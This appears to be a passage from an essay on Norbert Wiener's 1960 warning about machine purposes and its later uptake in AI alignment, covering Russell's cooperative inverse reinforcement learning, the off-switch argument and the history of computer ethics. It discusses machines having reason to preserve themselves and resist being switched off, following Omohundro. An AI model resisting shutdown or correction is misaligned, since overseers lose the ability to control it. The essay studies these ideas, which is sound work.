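They also had less reason to worry about machines' purposes. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) starts its history of machine alignment with the rule-based programs of the 1950s to the 1980s, which had explicitly defined goals but could not adapt. If such a program had the wrong goal, somebody could usually find the mistake in the code and fix it within an afternoon. The computer scientist Stuart Russell offers a related explanation, that AI, like economics and control theory, studied how to achieve objectives and assumed that someone else would supply them.

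### The same idea twice

When people began to worry again about the purposes given to machines, many did so without drawing on Wiener. A contributor to the site where Muehlhauser had found Good's paragraph read Wiener's 1960 article and posted extracts, saying they overlapped strongly with themes the site's members had been discussing. He matched passages with two of Yudkowsky's writings, "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) and "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), and with a debate about whether people would build AI as a tool or as an agent.

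In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", someone uses a wish-granting device to get his mother out of a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her body clear. The story closely resembles "The Monkey's Paw", yet the contributor presented the overlap as a discovery. His surprise is good evidence that Wiener's article was not common reading on the site. Yudkowsky could still have come across the idea second-hand, and both he and Wiener could have taken it from much older stories about wishes.

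In an article he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, which Freethink quotes, Wiener wrote that machines would do what people ask "and not what we ought to ask them to do". He illustrated this with the monkey's paw and genies in bottles. The article stayed in an archive until 2012, so nobody who wrote before then about machines that follow instructions literally was borrowing from it. But Wiener had also put the same stories in his published books, where those writers could have found them.

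Freethink also asserts that Wiener's concerns "have no doubt influenced" his successors in AI, but gives no evidence. For most of them, the only evidence is that their concerns resemble his, though for Russell there is more.

### Russell's machine that doesn't know what people want

Russell, who teaches at Berkeley, is the lead author of a standard AI textbook. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes him as the researcher most closely associated with the attempt to build machines that learn people's goals instead of receiving a fixed list of them. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell called the most likely source of trouble a "failure of value alignment" and quoted Wiener to explain what he meant. He then asked whether researchers could "tackle Wiener's warning head-on".

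Russell co-wrote a mathematical answer, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a game between a human and a robot. Both get the same reward, which depends on what the human values, but only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with a range of guesses and revises them as it watches her. Its designers give it the aim of serving the human's purpose, along with uncertainty about what that purpose is, instead of a finished purpose that might turn out to be wrong.

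In the paper's example, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.53, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she makes two paperclips and the robot assumes she is making what she likes best, it concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she hardly minds which she gets.

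| Human makes | Worth to her | Robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.06 | 90 paperclips | 47.70 | 48.76 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out a person's goals by watching her pursue them, assumes that she acts as if the machine weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is not, in general, her best strategy in a cooperative game with a robot. She gains by giving up a little at first to teach the robot, and asking questions is also worthwhile. This is close to what Wiener wanted from the translator who corrects a machine as it works.

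The same uncertainty can give a robot a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose it thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to its owner. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If it consults her first, and she allows the good action but switches the robot off before the bad one, the average rises to 5. A robot that was certain of its purpose would gain nothing by consulting her. Wiener had no such argument for why a machine would accept or resist being switched off. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. Russell drew on this argument, using the example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

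But the calculation favors consulting the owner only if she can tell the good action from the bad one in time. If she decided by tossing a coin, consulting her would be worth only 1 on average, and the robot would do better by ignoring her. Russell's robot can wait for its owner to decide, which helps with Wiener's worry about the speed of machines, but she may still lack the knowledge to decide well.

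In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) described further difficulties. People don't always choose what they want, so a machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed he was rational might infer that he wanted to lose. Different people want different things. Their preferences also change, and a machine might gradually mold them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

Russell knew Wiener's sentence and treated his own work as an answer to it, but that doesn't show that he got the problem from Wiener. He had proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, long before he applied it to this problem. In a short piece for the website Edge in 2014, he used the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas to make Wiener's point, but he credited the serious arguments to Omohundro, Bostrom and others. In his 2022 essay, he set out the whole approach starting from Turing's forecast that machines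 would take control, and he didn't cite Wiener.

According to *AI and Uncertainty*, Russell recalls being on sabbatical in Paris, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on his way to a choir rehearsal, when it struck him that the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience". His recollection doesn't involve cybernetics, so Wiener probably gave him an excellent statement of a problem he had already met elsewhere.

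### How one sentence spread

Russell did a great deal to make Wiener's sentence famous, however much Wiener influenced him. A small misquotation helps to trace his role. It doesn't change the meaning, but a shared error can show who copied from whom, as it does with medieval manuscripts. Wiener wrote of a machine with which people cannot "efficiently interfere". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues printed "interfere effectively", and so did Russell in his essay and in the slides where he set the quotation beside King Midas under the heading "Value misalignment".

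The philosopher Iason Gabriel quoted the sentence with the same slip and the same cut in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), which he co-wrote, repeats both and moves directly from Wiener to Russell. Each of these texts cites Wiener's article, but the quotation most likely came from Russell or from a copy that Russell and Gabriel both used, so the citations alone don't show that anyone read the original.

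Other writers quote Wiener's sentence in full. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) does so and credits him with having described the value alignment problem in 1960. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of methods for training chatbots, also quotes it and dates the beginning of concern about alignment to his article. The sentence also appears in 1Cademy's *Norbert Wiener's 1960 Warning on AI Alignment*, a set of study notes to a textbook on language models, which quotes it correctly but leaves out his reasons.

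Wiener also now has a standard place in histories of AI risk. *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Russell's classification of large-scale AI risks, traces the warnings from Butler and Čapek through Turing and Wiener to Good. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a popular account of the field, begins in 1935 with the young Walter Pitts, later Wiener's protégé, hiding from bullies in a library.

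These lists also serve as arguments. When Russell replied to experts who dismissed outsiders' fears, he wrote that it would be hard to call Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky unqualified to discuss AI. His reply was fair, although Papert had been willing to leave Wiener off the list of AI's leaders in 1968. That such people shared the worry makes it respectable but doesn't prove it correct.

### The founder of computer ethics

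Philosophers came to Wiener's work in a different way. In 1976 Walter Maner, who was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia, noticed that moral problems often changed when computers were involved. He proposed a new subject, which he named "computer ethics", and gave workshops on it around America. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, he did not know of Wiener's work on such questions at the time.

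Maner inspired the philosopher Terrell Bynum, among others, at a workshop in 1978. Bynum later edited a special issue on computers and ethics that became the best-selling issue in its journal's history. His *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (Bynum, 2000) nevertheless named Wiener as the founder of the field and dated the founding to Wiener's wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy* (van den Hoven and Weckert) credits Bynum with first bringing Wiener's importance to the attention of people interested in the ethics of information technology.

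Even if Wiener founded computer ethics, he didn't pass it on to the people who later developed it. By Bynum's own account, the field remained almost undeveloped until the mid-1960s. Interest then revived because of computer crime, government databases and, later, Weizenbaum's alarm at the reactions to ELIZA. Donn Parker, who studied computer crime, led the committee that wrote a code of ethics for the Association for Computing Machinery, adopted in 1973. Bynum himself came to the field through Maner. In his encyclopedia entry, Bynum concedes that Wiener apparently didn't see himself as creating a branch of ethics.

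Bynum therefore gave Wiener the title of "founder" retrospectively. It is more reasonable as a judgment about who first treated these questions seriously and at length than as a claim about who taught whom. Bynum also took four principles of justice from *The Human Use of Human Beings*, gave them names such as "the Principle of Freedom" and "the Principle of Benevolence", and reconstructed a four-step method from the way Wiener handled cases, because Wiener had never described one.

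The ideas Bynum recovered from Wiener are still valuable because alignment researchers passed over most of them. Wiener believed that people flourish by using their great capacity to learn, in ways as varied as their talents, and that a just society leaves them free to do so. His fourth principle holds that any compulsion a community needs should limit freedom no more than necessary. Bynum's list of Wiener's topics includes unemployment, the responsibilities of computer professionals, security, and the needs of people with disabilities, and a machine that reliably obeyed its owner could still do badly in all of these areas.

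### What the quotation leaves out

The shortened version of Wiener's warning has an ellipsis in place of the conditions that limit it to machines people cannot correct in time. At a public seminar, Russell shortened it further, saying that the purpose put into the machine has to be the one people desire, "otherwise we're toast" (Long Now, *The purpose that we put into the machine*).

Wiener's remedies were to get the purpose right and to keep people able to intervene. Someone who knew only the short version would miss the second and think that everything depended on the first. Yet Russell's own work on the off switch restores much of what his quotation leaves out.

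The word "we" in the 1960 sentence is a separate problem. It suggests that people share one purpose, but Wiener spent much of his life asking whose purposes machines would serve. The missile builders he refused to help knew exactly what they wanted, and so did the employers he warned Walter Reuther about. In both cases, the purpose put into the machine would have been one that somebody really desired.

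Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their robot to an employee. Economists have long studied employees who do what earns a bonus instead of what helps the firm, and the paper cites Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". But an employee has his own desires, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute misalignment in AI entirely to what the machine doesn't know about its principal, the person it serves. Their game includes only one human and one robot, so it doesn't address a principal whose wishes harm other people.

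Later writers have begun to fill the gap. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* observes that most technical discussion imagines one person with one agent, and calls for serious thought about alignment with a whole society. *TASRA* devotes a category to harms for which no single institution is primarily responsible. Wiener had also worried about such harms when he compared organizations to machines made of people, but *TASRA* cites him only for his remark about machines' purposes.

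The maker's duty is also missing from the quotation. The quoted sentence includes the instruction to "be quite sure", but not what people should do if they can't be. Wiener thought that a scientist might then have to refuse the work, or tell the public and the unions what was coming.

Wiener asked several questions, and the one quoted most often is the one a computer scientist can most easily turn into a research problem. A paper on reward functions can reasonably open with that quotation and leave out assembly lines, but the omissions matter when someone cites Wiener as proof that the field has always asked the same question.

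### A good ancestor or a poor one?

In 2019 the literary agent John Brockman published *Possible Minds*, in which 25 contributors wrote about AI with Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* in mind. The psychologist Steven Pinker called Wiener's book the volume's touchstone and admired it for celebrating the explanation of the mind through information, computation and control. Russell titled his chapter "The Purpose Put into the Machine".

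In *Possible Minds*, Seth Lloyd, who works on quantum computers at MIT, called Wiener's book both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong" (Lloyd, 2019). His essay, which Slate adapted as *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, lists Wiener's mistakes. Wiener expected the price of computers to fall from hundreds of thousands of dollars to tens of thousands, and did not foresee the enormous growth in computing power that followed. In 1948 he predicted chess machines that would look two or three moves ahead. He thought artificial limbs controlled by the wearer's nerves were nearly ready, but seventy years later they were still at a very early stage.

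Lloyd's broader complaint is that Wiener saw control everywhere and so could not imagine technology in which innovation comes from below, as it did on the internet. Lloyd called the attempt to apply cybernetics to language, law and society an almost unequivocal failure, after a period of hype he compared to the dot-com boom.

These are fair criticisms of Wiener as a forecaster. Lloyd argued that such lapses should make people doubt predictions of superintelligence. But Wiener's worst errors about computers were underestimates, so they are a poor reason to expect slow progress now. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon, whom Lloyd also quotes, suits the argument better, since he predicted in the 1960s that machines would do any human work within 20 years. Lloyd was also too cautious. He wrote that education is as hard and slow for computers as for teenagers, but by late 2026 AI systems were proving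 theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

The stronger argument against treating Wiener as an ancestor is that much of the present worry came from other people. He had no theory of why a capable machine would resist correction, which came from Omohundro, and no account of machines improving machines, which came from Good. He offered examples, but later researchers wanted a method. Without his 1960 article, Russell could probably have written the same mathematics and introduced it with the story of King Midas.

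However, Wiener's sentence about purposes is a conditional, not a forecast, so the price of computers has no bearing on it. It also doesn't depend on how the machine works inside, which helped it stay relevant through the decades when most AI researchers wrote explicit rules and makes it applicable to the systems that replaced rule-based ones. Although Lloyd criticizes Wiener, he treats Wiener's work on the brain and on machine perception as a direct precursor of today's neural networks. Those networks learn in the sense Wiener defined in 1964, and their makers still have to choose the criterion.

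Lloyd also thinks *The Human Use of Human Beings* has more to teach people now than when it was first published. In it, Wiener warned that democracies might grow authoritarian while fighting authoritarian enemies, and that governments would exploit the new machines. His warnings can be useful today even if they didn't influence later writers. Readers who trace a favorite quotation back to Wiener will find that he was also asking who would own the machine.
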